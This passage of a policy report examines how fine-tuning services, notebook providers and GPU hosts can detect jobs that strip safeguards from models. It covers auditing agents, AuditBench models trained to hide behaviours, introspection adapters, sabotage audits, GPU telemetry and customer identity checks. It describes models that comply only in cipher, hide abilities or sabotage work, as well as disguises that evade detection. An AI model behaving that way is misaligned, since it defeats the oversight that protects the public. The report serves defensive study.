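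The five harmless jobs were also difficult. One used HelpSteer and another used a general set of instructions. The others covered proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, over 1,400 in total. The table shows the percentage of harmful jobs detected at three false positive rates.

| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
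|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard safety test | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All of these, plus summaries and programming | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten audits and a final review, using data and questions | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

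The agent did best with its full set of tools, detecting 56.2 percent of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1 percent false positive rate. It caught every type of harmful job at least some of the time and could often explain what the job was designed to do. It learned some of the ciphers by reading the training data and used them to question the model.

However, the 1 percent false-alarm rate is based on very little data. With each set of tools, the researchers ran 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones, so the headline result reflects 90 correct flags and one false alarm. If the threshold is high enough to avoid that false alarm, detection falls to 6.2 percent. One error in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent. The uncertainty here is wider, because the 100 audits covered only five models and so were not really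 independent. A service that cares most about avoiding false alarms might do better with fewer tools, since the agent without summaries or programming still had a detection rate of 45.3 percent with no false alarms.

Training on harmless data that weakens a model's safeguards caused the most difficulty. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. Training on general instructions had also weakened refusals slightly, and the more freedom the agent had to question a model, the more of these small losses it found. Egler and colleagues counted high scores for such models as errors because the data was harmless, but acknowledged that some of the agent's reasons were justified. Some of those errors would count as successes if the scores were judged against the resulting models instead of the data. Other high scores were plainly mistaken,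 such as the protein model's, which the agent gave because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

The choice of auditor made some difference. With access to only the data and questions, and at a 1 percent false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 percent and Sonnet 4 caught 20.3 percent. Both models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best available, so a newer auditor might do better. The researchers tried to distract the auditing agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

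Auditing agents still appear far from reliable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. An agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. With additional tools, the rate ranged from 22 to 58 percent. The best tools used a second model to generate many varied prompts, while tools for reading internal activity generally helped less. Agents sometimes neglected a useful tool or could not pick out the relevant evidence from its output, so a probe that performs well by itself may not work as well when an agent uses it.

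Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In a test on nine models that complied with harmful requests only in cipher, 57.8 percent of attempts produced a correct description, and seven of the models produced at least one. This is close to the auditing agent's 56.2 percent, but the scoring was more generous, because an attempt counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. The test also included no harmless jobs. In a separate test, 33 percent of answers from models that were hiding their abilities reported this, but so did 15.8 percent of answers from models with other faults. A service could use that difference as a clue, but it would need more evidence to block a job.

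### What the rates mean when harmful jobs are rare

Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs, of which 50 are harmful. At its best rates, the auditing agent would catch about 28 of these and miss 22. It would also flag 1 percent of the 9,950 harmless jobs, or about 100. Only 28 of its 128 flags, or 22 percent, would be right.

If only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, the service would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 harmless ones, so about 5 percent of the flagged jobs would be harmful. This share is lower than before because there are fewer harmful jobs to find, not because the agent is less accurate. The table adds two other cases: the agent's results at 5 percent false positives, and a hypothetical check that catches every harmful job with 2.5 percent false positives, the upper limit in *CANARY*.

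| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.2% | 1% | 28 | 100 | 22% | 51 hours |
| 10 | 56.2% | 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% | 42 hours |
| 50 | 60.1% | 5% | 30 | 498 | 6% | 211 hours |
| 50 | 100% | 2.5% | 50 | 249 | 17% | 120 hours |

Even the check that catches every harmful job is wrong about five of every six jobs it flags. When harmful jobs are this rare, reducing false positives raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching the last few harmful jobs does. No service should ban customers automatically based on any of these checks, because most of the banned customers would have done nothing wrong.

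The obvious remedy is to have a person review every flag. The review times in the table assume 24 minutes per job, based on an experiment at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher two hours and a large set of reports from an automated auditor to decide which of five models had been trained to sabotage the company's work. The researcher classified all five correctly. The auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence on the other two was in individual transcripts and got lost when the system combined thousands of them.

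An estimate based on this result would probably be too optimistic. The reviewer was an Anthropic specialist, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and detecting sabotage is a different problem from detecting lost refusals. The reviewer also gave the two harmless models up to a 50 percent chance of being saboteurs, which in practice would have led to further investigation.

A service could still afford both the audits and the reviewers. At an assumed $100 an hour, reviewing 128 flags would cost about $5,100, or roughly $180 for each harmful job caught. If only 10 jobs were harmful, the review would cost about $4,200, or $750 for each one caught. Egler and colleagues put a basic automated audit at about $1 and their average fine-tuning job at $120, so 10,000 jobs would bring in $1.2 million and cost at least $10,000 to audit, and more with the full set of tools.

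Reviewers would not find the 22 harmful jobs the agent missed, because those jobs would never reach them. Reviewing all 10,000 jobs by hand would take 4,000 hours, about two years' work for one person, and cost a third of the revenue. Review also delays about 100 innocent customers and requires someone to read their data, which is awkward for a service with private evaluations, such as Azure.

Running the automated audit again on flagged jobs would spare customers some of this, but it may repeat the same mistake. The model that kept using the word "record" triggered a false alarm in all three runs. The method in the last row of the auditing table is more promising. It runs ten separate audits, then a final one that can read their transcripts and investigate further. It caught 49.4 percent of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6 percent for a single audit using the same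 tools. At about $10 or more per job, it would take at least 8 percent of the revenue. If its true false positive rate were one in a thousand, the service would catch about 25 of the 50 harmful jobs and flag 10 harmless ones, so roughly 70 percent of its flags would be right. But the test included only five harmless models, far too few to establish whether the rate is that low.

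## What notebook services and GPU hosts can see and stop

Notebook services and GPU hosts run the customer's code, so they don't automatically know what a job is doing, as fine-tuning services do when they run their own training code. Before they can judge a job, they have to work out whether it is changing a model at all, and most of the evidence is in places they don't normally look.

### What a host can observe

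*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what hosts record, drawing on six interviews with commercial providers and the privacy policies of a sample of large and small ones. Hosts keep names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers. They also know what hardware each customer rented and for how long. To maintain the service, they log power consumption and traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each chip is used. Customers can fake much of the account data, but they can hardly alter the record of hardware and hours.

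Hosts generally don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings, although many could. A rented virtual machine runs on a hypervisor, the host's software for dividing one physical computer among several customers, which can read the virtual machine's memory. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but data generally has to be unencrypted while a computer processes it, as Computer Weekly points out.

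The main restraints are therefore the host's own rules and privacy law, which varies by country. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot inspect or retain a customer's code and data "by design". Google Cloud employees must give a valid justification to access customer data, and some access requires several employees to cooperate. Customers put confidential records on these machines, and many would probably leave a host that routinely read everything in search of a rare offence.

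The table compares three kinds of service. It shows what is technically visible, whether or not the host looks.

| | Free notebook | Rented virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Account** | A log-in, often without payment details | Account and payment details | Account and payment details |
| **Code and packages** | The notebook's text, which often includes the commands that install packages | Files on the disk, if the host scans it | Hidden while in use |
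| **Data and weights** | On the provider's temporary machine | On the disk and in memory | Hidden while in use |
| **Network traffic** | Volume and destination; the contents are usually encrypted | The same | The same |
| **GPU load** | Running time, power and chip use | Running time, power and chip use | Running time and power; fewer chip readings |

Google Colab, a free notebook service with paid tiers, stores notebooks in the user's Google Drive or loads them from the code-sharing site GitHub. The code runs on a virtual machine that Google deletes after it has been idle for a while. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (October 2026 version) says that human reviewers may read the prompts and related code of people who use Colab's AI assistant. But Google stores this material so that it can't tell who provided it, which means a reviewer who came across safeguard removal there could not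 use the material to trace the account.

### Google Colab and deepfakes

Colab has already banned one kind of model training. Hobbyists used its GPUs to train deepfake models, which put one person's face on another in a video and can need more graphics memory than a home computer has. In 2022, Google added deepfakes to Colab's list of disallowed activities without announcing it. A developer of the deepfake tool DeepFaceLab noticed the change when a message appeared during training. It began "You may be executing code that is disallowed" and warned that running the code might restrict future use of Colab, according to TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*.

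Users reported the warning with DeepFaceLab but not with FaceSwap, a less common tool for the same job, according to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*. Google does not explain how its abuse detection works, but a system that recognises particular programs rather than deepfake training in general would probably produce this result.

Google had given no reason for the ban when TechRadar reported it. According to The Decoder, FaceSwap co-developer Matt Tora assumed that Google wanted to keep a limited resource for AI researchers, which he found understandable. The more obvious guess is that Google had ethical concerns, since people use deepfakes for fake news and revenge porn.

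Google's later rules for Colab, in the April 2024 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, contain two lists of restrictions. The first applies to every machine that Colab manages, whether or not the user pays. It bans file hosting and other unrelated web services, torrents, connections to remote proxies, cryptocurrency mining, denial-of-service attacks, password cracking, using several accounts to get around limits, and creating deepfakes. The second applies only to free users, who can remove its limits by paying. It covers remote control, chess training, distributed computing, and working mainly through a web interface instead of the notebook.

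Google's decision to put deepfakes on the first list suggests that, at least by 2024, it was worried about abuse as well as the use of free GPUs. If free GPUs had been its only concern, it could have put deepfakes on the second list. The placement is not conclusive evidence, because mining is also on the first list and is largely a problem of cost. It was also unclear in 2022 whether the deepfake ban covered paying users.

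The limit on web interfaces has more to do with resources. It affects people who run image generators and similar programs through a web page on Colab's machines. Google calls these "popular and impressive" but says they need a lot of computing power and are not a priority for the free tier, where it often ends such sessions. Google acknowledges that it does not end every session that matches its descriptions.

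Neither of the 2024 lists mentions safeguard removal. Google has changed the rules quietly before, so this is certain only for 2024. Under the October 2026 version, Colab still restricts actions that harm others or bypass its policies and gives priority to people programming in a notebook. Someone fine-tuning a small model there is using Colab much as Google intends.

Colab's additional terms of service, dated May 2024 (Google, 2024), make the restrictions in the FAQ binding and require users to follow the terms of any third-party software or content they connect to. Those terms would plausibly include a model licence that restricts safeguard removal, like the policy for Thinking Machines' Inkling models. But Google does not commit to monitoring third-party offerings, so the model's developer would probably have to discover any breach itself.

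### Why mining is easier to police

Hosts do look for cryptocurrency mining, in which computers run enormous numbers of calculations to earn digital coins. Intruders often do this on hacked accounts. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, which announced the company's detector, cites a recent report in which 86 percent of the compromised cloud machines had been used for mining.

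The detector works from the hypervisor. Google Cloud scans a virtual machine's memory as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the machine. It compares running programs with known mining software and looks for patterns typical of mining calculations. A related check copies the machine's disk at least once a day and searches the copy for known malware. These checks show that a host can inspect customers' machines automatically and at scale when it has something definite to look for.

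The alerts go to the customer, who can also turn the service off. That makes sense for mining, because the customer is often the victim, paying for the intruder's electricity. But when the customer is the one removing safeguards, an alert would achieve nothing unless the host also received it and acted.

Mining is also easier to catch because miners earn more the longer they keep going, which gives even infrequent scans many chances to find them. Safeguard removal ends once the model has been altered, which can take minutes for a small model. Removal takes longer on a very large model, but so does any other training on a model of that size, so a long run doesn't distinguish the two.

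The load on the chip can also reveal mining. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a test of six workloads on one NVIDIA GPU, including a program that imitated a miner. That program drew a steady 87 watts, twice the idle level and about a quarter of what training drew, while the reading for the chip's main processing units stayed at zero. According to the paper, no legitimate kind of work produces this combination. Real miners may behave differently, and the test covered only one chip. Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests, however, involves the same calculations as fine-tuning it to sort invoices, so there is no reason to expect an equally distinctive pattern.

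Hosts also have a financial reason to stop cryptocurrency mining. Mining on a free notebook uses computing power the host is giving away, and mining on a hacked account leads to disputed bills. A customer who removes a model's safeguards on a rented GPU pays like any other customer, so the host isn't losing money on the job, though it may still want to protect its reputation or avoid legal trouble.

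### Recognising training from the outside

Several research groups have tried to identify AI training without reading the customer's code or data. They mostly want to help governments verify limits on very large training runs, but the methods also work on single chips.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that tells training from other work using nine standard readings from NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, covering training, inference (using a finished model to produce answers) and other work such as mining and video processing. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

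The classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of data as with 30, so short jobs can be detected too. But the false positive rate applies to each 30-second stretch, not to a whole job. If a customer runs a chatbot all day, the classifier could wrongly flag any of thousands of stretches, so a host would have to combine many readings before acting.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. The method does not rely on software readings that the operator could falsify. A GPU host already has physical access to its machines, but it would need to install and maintain the probes.

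Both pairs of researchers also tested training they had disguised. Adapter training was the hardest to detect because it changes few weights and leaves a shorter trace. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43 percent of disguised adapter training when it had not been trained on that disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp caught between 48 and 88 percent, and at least 98 percent after adding a rule aimed at the trace that remains. Their disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A slowdown like that is expensive for a company training a huge model, but it matters much less to a person whose job would otherwise take an hour.

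Results on real services could be worse. Heim and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy, but note that the researchers had mostly created the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a host had to report each suspected case to a regulator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also warns that when customers share chips, virtualisation hides low-level readings and can prevent a host from working out who used what.

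Even a perfect classifier of this kind could establish only that a chip is training a model, not that the training removes safeguards. Training is lawful and a common reason to rent a chip. Suppose 3,000 of a host's 10,000 jobs train a model, and 10 of those 3,000 remove safeguards. The classifier would flag all 3,000, and only one flag in 300 would be for a job that removes safeguards. It could also miss abliteration altogether, because it would not count direct editing of the weights as training. The classifier does not examine data or weights, which Rahman and Tajdari present as an advantage because it protects customers' privacy, but this is its main limitation for a host trying to tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless.

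### Confidential computing

Some customers rent machines whose memory the host cannot read. These machines use confidential computing, which runs a job inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware sealed off from the rest of the system. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the technique began with ordinary processors, and NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with its Hopper generation. NVIDIA says the protection keeps out even an operator with access to the hypervisor or the system itself.

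NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists fine-tuning datasets and model weights among the things confidential computing protects, and the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips support it too. The host cannot search a confidential machine's memory for known software, so Google Cloud's cryptocurrency-mining detector does not work on these machines. NVIDIA's full confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters. The host still knows who rented the machine and for how long, and could presumably measure its power draw from outside.

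The host decides whether to offer this protection, because its hypervisor issues the commands that turn it on. It could therefore reserve confidential GPUs for customers it has vetted. Heim and colleagues also see a more constructive use, in which a customer proves a fact about a job to the host or a regulator without revealing the rest. They expected this to need further technical work.

### Measures within reach

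A host could search notebooks or virtual machines for widely used safeguard-removal software, much as Google Cloud searches for cryptocurrency-mining software. This might cost a notebook service fairly little. The search would catch people who use a popular tool unmodified, but not those who write their own code or use general-purpose training software. It would also flag academics who study refusals and security researchers who need a model that doesn't refuse, so a match would be a poor reason to close an account automatically.

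A warning is a better response to such uncertain evidence, because a mistaken one does little harm to an honest user. It could deter a student who is following an online tutorial and has not thought about the rules. Someone who knows what they are doing can ignore it. Neither TechRadar nor The Decoder reported how many DeepFaceLab users stopped after seeing Google's message.

Providers can enforce quotas without judging the job. Free Colab sessions last at most 12 hours, and Google heavily restricts access to GPUs. These limits keep the largest models out of free notebooks, since altering GLM-5.3 would take an experienced team about 600 GPU hours by Anthropic's cost estimate, but they do little to stop people from altering small ones. Tighter quotas would mainly hurt students and researchers without a budget, the people Google says the free tier is for.

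Hosts are best placed to act when someone else, such as a model hub, a developer or the police, identifies a suspicious account. The host can then check what hardware the account used and when, look at any files its rules or a court order allow, and close the account. Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as highly feasible, but a host cannot block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

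But few people will report a modified model that the customer never shares, and by the time a report arrives, the customer may have downloaded the weights. On Colab, the virtual machine may also be gone, leaving only the notebook in the user's Drive. Any evidence the host does find may show that someone removed a model's safeguards but not why, so the host should ask for an explanation before closing the account.

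## What identity checks on customers add

When a host or fine-tuning service closes an account, the customer can often open another with a new email address. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules make this harder by requiring the company to verify each customer's identity. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and the US Commerce Department proposed one for cloud companies in 2024.

### How banks check their customers

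A bank asks a new customer for a name, address, date of birth and identity number, and verifies the answers against documents or databases. It then monitors the account for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer, and reports suspicious ones to the government. US rules require only a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows the customer's identity.

The checks can be slow and expensive. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, cites a 2022 survey in which a single review took banks 31 to 210 days and cost them $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews and has reason to stress the expense. Reviews that last months presumably concern companies with complicated ownership rather than students opening their first account.

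The results look poor for the money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze under 1 percent of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that about a tenth of suspicious-transaction reports from banks and other firms led to further investigation. Both figures are old, and neither measures how many criminals the checks kept away from banks.

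Banks' identity checks would carry over to computing fairly easily, since a cloud company can ask for a passport just as a bank can. Their monitoring would be harder to carry over. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of every payment because it makes the payment, while a GPU host normally sees only which chips a customer used and for how long. A fine-tuning service that reads the training file sees more, so its position is closer to a bank's.

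Reporting suspicious customers is also harder for cloud companies than for banks. US law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), so a company that flags a customer takes a legal risk. Someone altering a small model at home also doesn't need a cloud company, whereas most people who launder large sums need a bank at some point.

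### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out the Commerce Department's plan for identity checks in cloud computing. The bureau, which runs US export controls, was mainly worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and then quickly move to new ones. It also wanted to know which foreigners were training large AI models on American machines.

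The plan covers any US person or company that offers computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The definition clearly covers GPU hosts. It probably also covers free notebook services such as Colab, because it includes free and trial offers. A fine-tuning service that runs only its own training code might fall outside it, since the customer supplies data rather than software. A model hub that only stores files might also fall outside it, although the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the wording was vague enough to cover blogging platforms.

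Providers would have to verify only foreign customers, including any foreigner who owns at least a quarter of a corporate customer. An American removing safeguards on a rented GPU would be exempt. But the provider would first have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish that the customer was American, so in practice it would have to ask every customer for some information.

From each foreign customer, the provider would collect:

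- a full name, an address and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

None of the listed details concern what the customer does with the machine. The provider would verify them before opening the account, through documents or other methods, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Its written procedures would have to set out when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity.

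A provider's regular reports would mostly cover its own procedures. Each year it would certify to the department that its checks were up to date, describe its tools for detecting malicious activity and large training runs, and state how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. It would not routinely hand over a list of everyone it had checked.

The provider would have to file a separate report within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer's job could train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. It would have to name the customer and estimate the number of operations in the training run. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that *knowledge* includes awareness of a high probability, which a regulator can infer from willful blindness. A provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding information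 about a job, but the proposal did not clearly require it to read customers' code.

Foreign resellers, companies that buy American computing power and sell it on, would have to run the same checks. The law firm DWT points out that the government could not enforce this directly. The American provider would have to police its resellers and drop those that failed to comply. Providers that broke the rules could face civil penalties of $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and people who broke them willfully could go to prison.

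Providers could also apply to the bureau for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the training reports, if they ran an approved programme to detect and respond to signs of abuse. For safeguard removal, such a programme would currently be a poor substitute for identity checks, because hosts have no good way to detect it.

### What happened to the proposal, and to the House bills

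The proposal rested on two executive orders. Order 13984, from January 2021, called for providers to verify foreign customers and authorized the department to restrict accounts used for cyberattacks. Order 14110, from October 2023, added the reports on AI training and the checks by foreign resellers. President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025, which removed the basis for those two additions but not for the identity checks.

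The department could therefore still have finished the part that matters most here, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. Comments closed in April 2024, and a March 2025 copy of AGORA still listed the rule as proposed. Even a final rule might now have a serious gap, because a customer who did not want to show a passport could look for a foreign reseller.

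In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill to revive the idea. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would also pass the results to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies if a customer had links to certain foreign entities. For five years, the department would report to Congress what share of those customers had malicious intent and how it had determined this. These reports would be useful because there is little evidence on either point now.

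The draft's bill number is blank, and there is no sign that a committee took it up. It is easy to confuse with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, the day after the date on Gottheimer's draft, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). That act would let the government apply export controls to foreigners who use American chips over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decided the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It was due to go to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

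Gottheimer tried again in June with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. Accounts of their Cloud Security Act differ. Gottheimer's office describes a bill that lets cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* describes a bill that requires KYC checks, in wording that closely matches the January draft, and adds that the bill had no number yet. The difference matters because a voluntary channel would remove the legal risk of reporting a customer but would not give a company any new information about who the customer was.

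The US government has introduced some customer checks through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a January 2026 rule, changed how the government reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. Exporters must list any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places and verify know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

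A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips abroad that it could not import. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that serves customers from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries above a certain scale. Customers count as Chinese if their ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so data centre operators have to find out who owns their customers.

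The limit is far above anything safeguard removal needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. NVIDIA's H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Altering GLM-5.3 on 64 H100s for a day and a half would use about a twelfth of that number.

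### Why rules for large training runs miss safeguard removal

Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The Commerce proposal set no number and left the technical conditions to later rules, but it dealt with the same kind of very large training run.

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 million tokens therefore takes about

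6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 4.8 × 10^16 operations.

This is about two billion times below the threshold. A modern GPU running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in two minutes. At the same speed, the 2,200 GPU hours that Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 come to about 3 × 10^21 operations, which is still about 30,000 times below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover the smaller job would also cover almost everyone who trains a language model, including students doing coursework.

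The proposal could be read more broadly, so that a small fine-tuning job on a sufficiently large model might count. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes fine-tuning, and its criteria include the kind of model the job produces as well as the size of the job. But many open-weight models would still be too small. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Abliteration might not count at all, because it is not obviously learning from data.

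A threshold on training compute is a reasonable way to find companies building powerful new models, but removing safeguards takes little computing because someone else has already trained the model.

### What identity adds to imperfect detection

Suppose a fine-tuning service has a 56.2 percent chance of catching each harmful job, the auditing agent's best detection rate at 1 percent false positives, and permanently bans a customer the first time it catches one. The customer has about an 8 percent chance (0.438³) of completing three harmful jobs without being caught. If the customer can return under a new name after each ban, the chance of getting at least one of three jobs through is about 82 percent (1 − 0.562³).

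Those two figures measure different things, so comparing them overstates what identity checks achieve. Someone who wants a single altered model needs only one success rather than three. With a permanent ban, that person succeeds only if the first job gets through, which happens 44 percent of the time. The table shows the two cases separately.

| Harmful jobs attempted | Permanent ban: all get through | Permanent ban: at least one gets through | New name after each ban: at least one gets through |
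|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 8% | 44% | 82% |
| 5 | 2% | 44% | 94% |

Over three attempts, a reliable identity check roughly halves the chance that the customer ends up with an altered model, though it makes no difference to the first attempt. It does more against people who need many altered models, such as someone who sells them or adapts a new one for each task.

The calculation assumes that every job has the same chance of detection, that the results are independent, and that the service acts before the customer receives the model. It also assumes that the person keeps trying and that the ban holds. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the auditor always misses one kind of job and always catches another, a rejected job would be caught again under a new name, so preventing the repeat gains nothing. People who learn from a rejection and change their data could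 succeed more often than the table shows. The ban also covers only one service unless companies share the names of people they have barred.

Permanent bans also pose a serious risk to honest customers. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1 percent, a business that runs 20 harmless jobs has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag, and one that runs 100 has a 63 percent chance. Banning customers after one flag would eventually drive out many of the best ones. Waiting for a second flag would spare some of them but also give dishonest customers another try.

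Knowing who a customer is helps even when no single check is conclusive. A service that knows five jobs came from the same person can consider them together, and five borderline results are more suspicious than one. If a model is later used in a crime, investigators have a person to question. That prospect might deter some people from trying to remove safeguards, though there is no good measure of how many.

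### Identity-based limits at AI companies

AI companies already require proof of identity for some services. In 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted to use its more advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit makes it slower and more expensive, but not impossible, to replace a banned account.

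Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI may know the app's developer but not the user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, to every request. Developers can create the code by scrambling the user's email address or account number, so OpenAI can recognise a repeat user without learning their name. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user broke its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models without blocking the developer's other users.

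The identifiers are optional, and each is only as reliable as the developer's sign-up process. In its guidance, OpenAI tells developers to make sure that blocked users can't just open a new account. It also says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so mistaken blocks stay in place. As of that guidance, OpenAI may restrict identifiers over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It first warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, and usually cuts off its access to GPT-5 if such requests continue for about a week.

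Trusted-access programmes use identity checks to give approved customers a less restricted service. OpenAI has one for life science researchers whose work requires it. A legitimate researcher with access to a model that answers technical questions has less reason to remove another model's safeguards. The company also gets some evidence of the researcher's purpose, such as an employer or a research project, which a training file rarely contains. This is probably the best use of identity checks for closed models. It is less effective for open-weight models, because anyone the company turns down can alter a public copy.

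### False accounts and resellers

No published figure seems to establish how often identity checks on cloud customers fail. A provider can count only the false accounts it finds. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, which it does not offer in China. Large-scale account fraud is therefore possible at a leading AI company, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts.

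Resellers are a further weakness, because the provider may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2024 that foreign resellers might not track identity at all. It could not estimate how many such resellers there were, since providers keep that information confidential, yet its cost estimate assumed that they would comply. Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, NPR, 2026). The November rule is supposed to stop such arrangements through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

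In September 2023, before the Commerce proposal appeared, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, made up of industry executives, concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors. Some commenters on an earlier version of the plan also thought such actors were "savvy enough to avoid identity verification". That is plausible for a government's hackers, but someone unwilling to risk using a false document may give up. Like Colab's warnings, the checks would probably deter mainly people with little skill or determination, who are also least able to do harm with an altered model.

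### What the checks cost honest customers

Industry's main objection is that finding foreign customers means checking everyone. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the government should not require "everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". Its members would have to pay for the checks, so it is not neutral, but the privacy problem is real. A host that now holds an email address and a card number would also keep identity records and a log of when and from where each foreign customer connected, and a thief who broke in could steal all of it.

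Some people would lose access altogether. They may lack an accepted document or a bank card, live in a country the service does not support, or have good reason not to tell a foreign company who they are. Students and independent researchers are more likely to have these problems than large firms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an employee would take 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer, and that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is so wide largely because the bureau did not know how many resellers the rule would cover. The bureau considered exempting small companies but decided that attackers would then use those companies. The coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized, replied that such companies could not afford the lawyers needed to interpret the rule and would have to operate under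 constant uncertainty.

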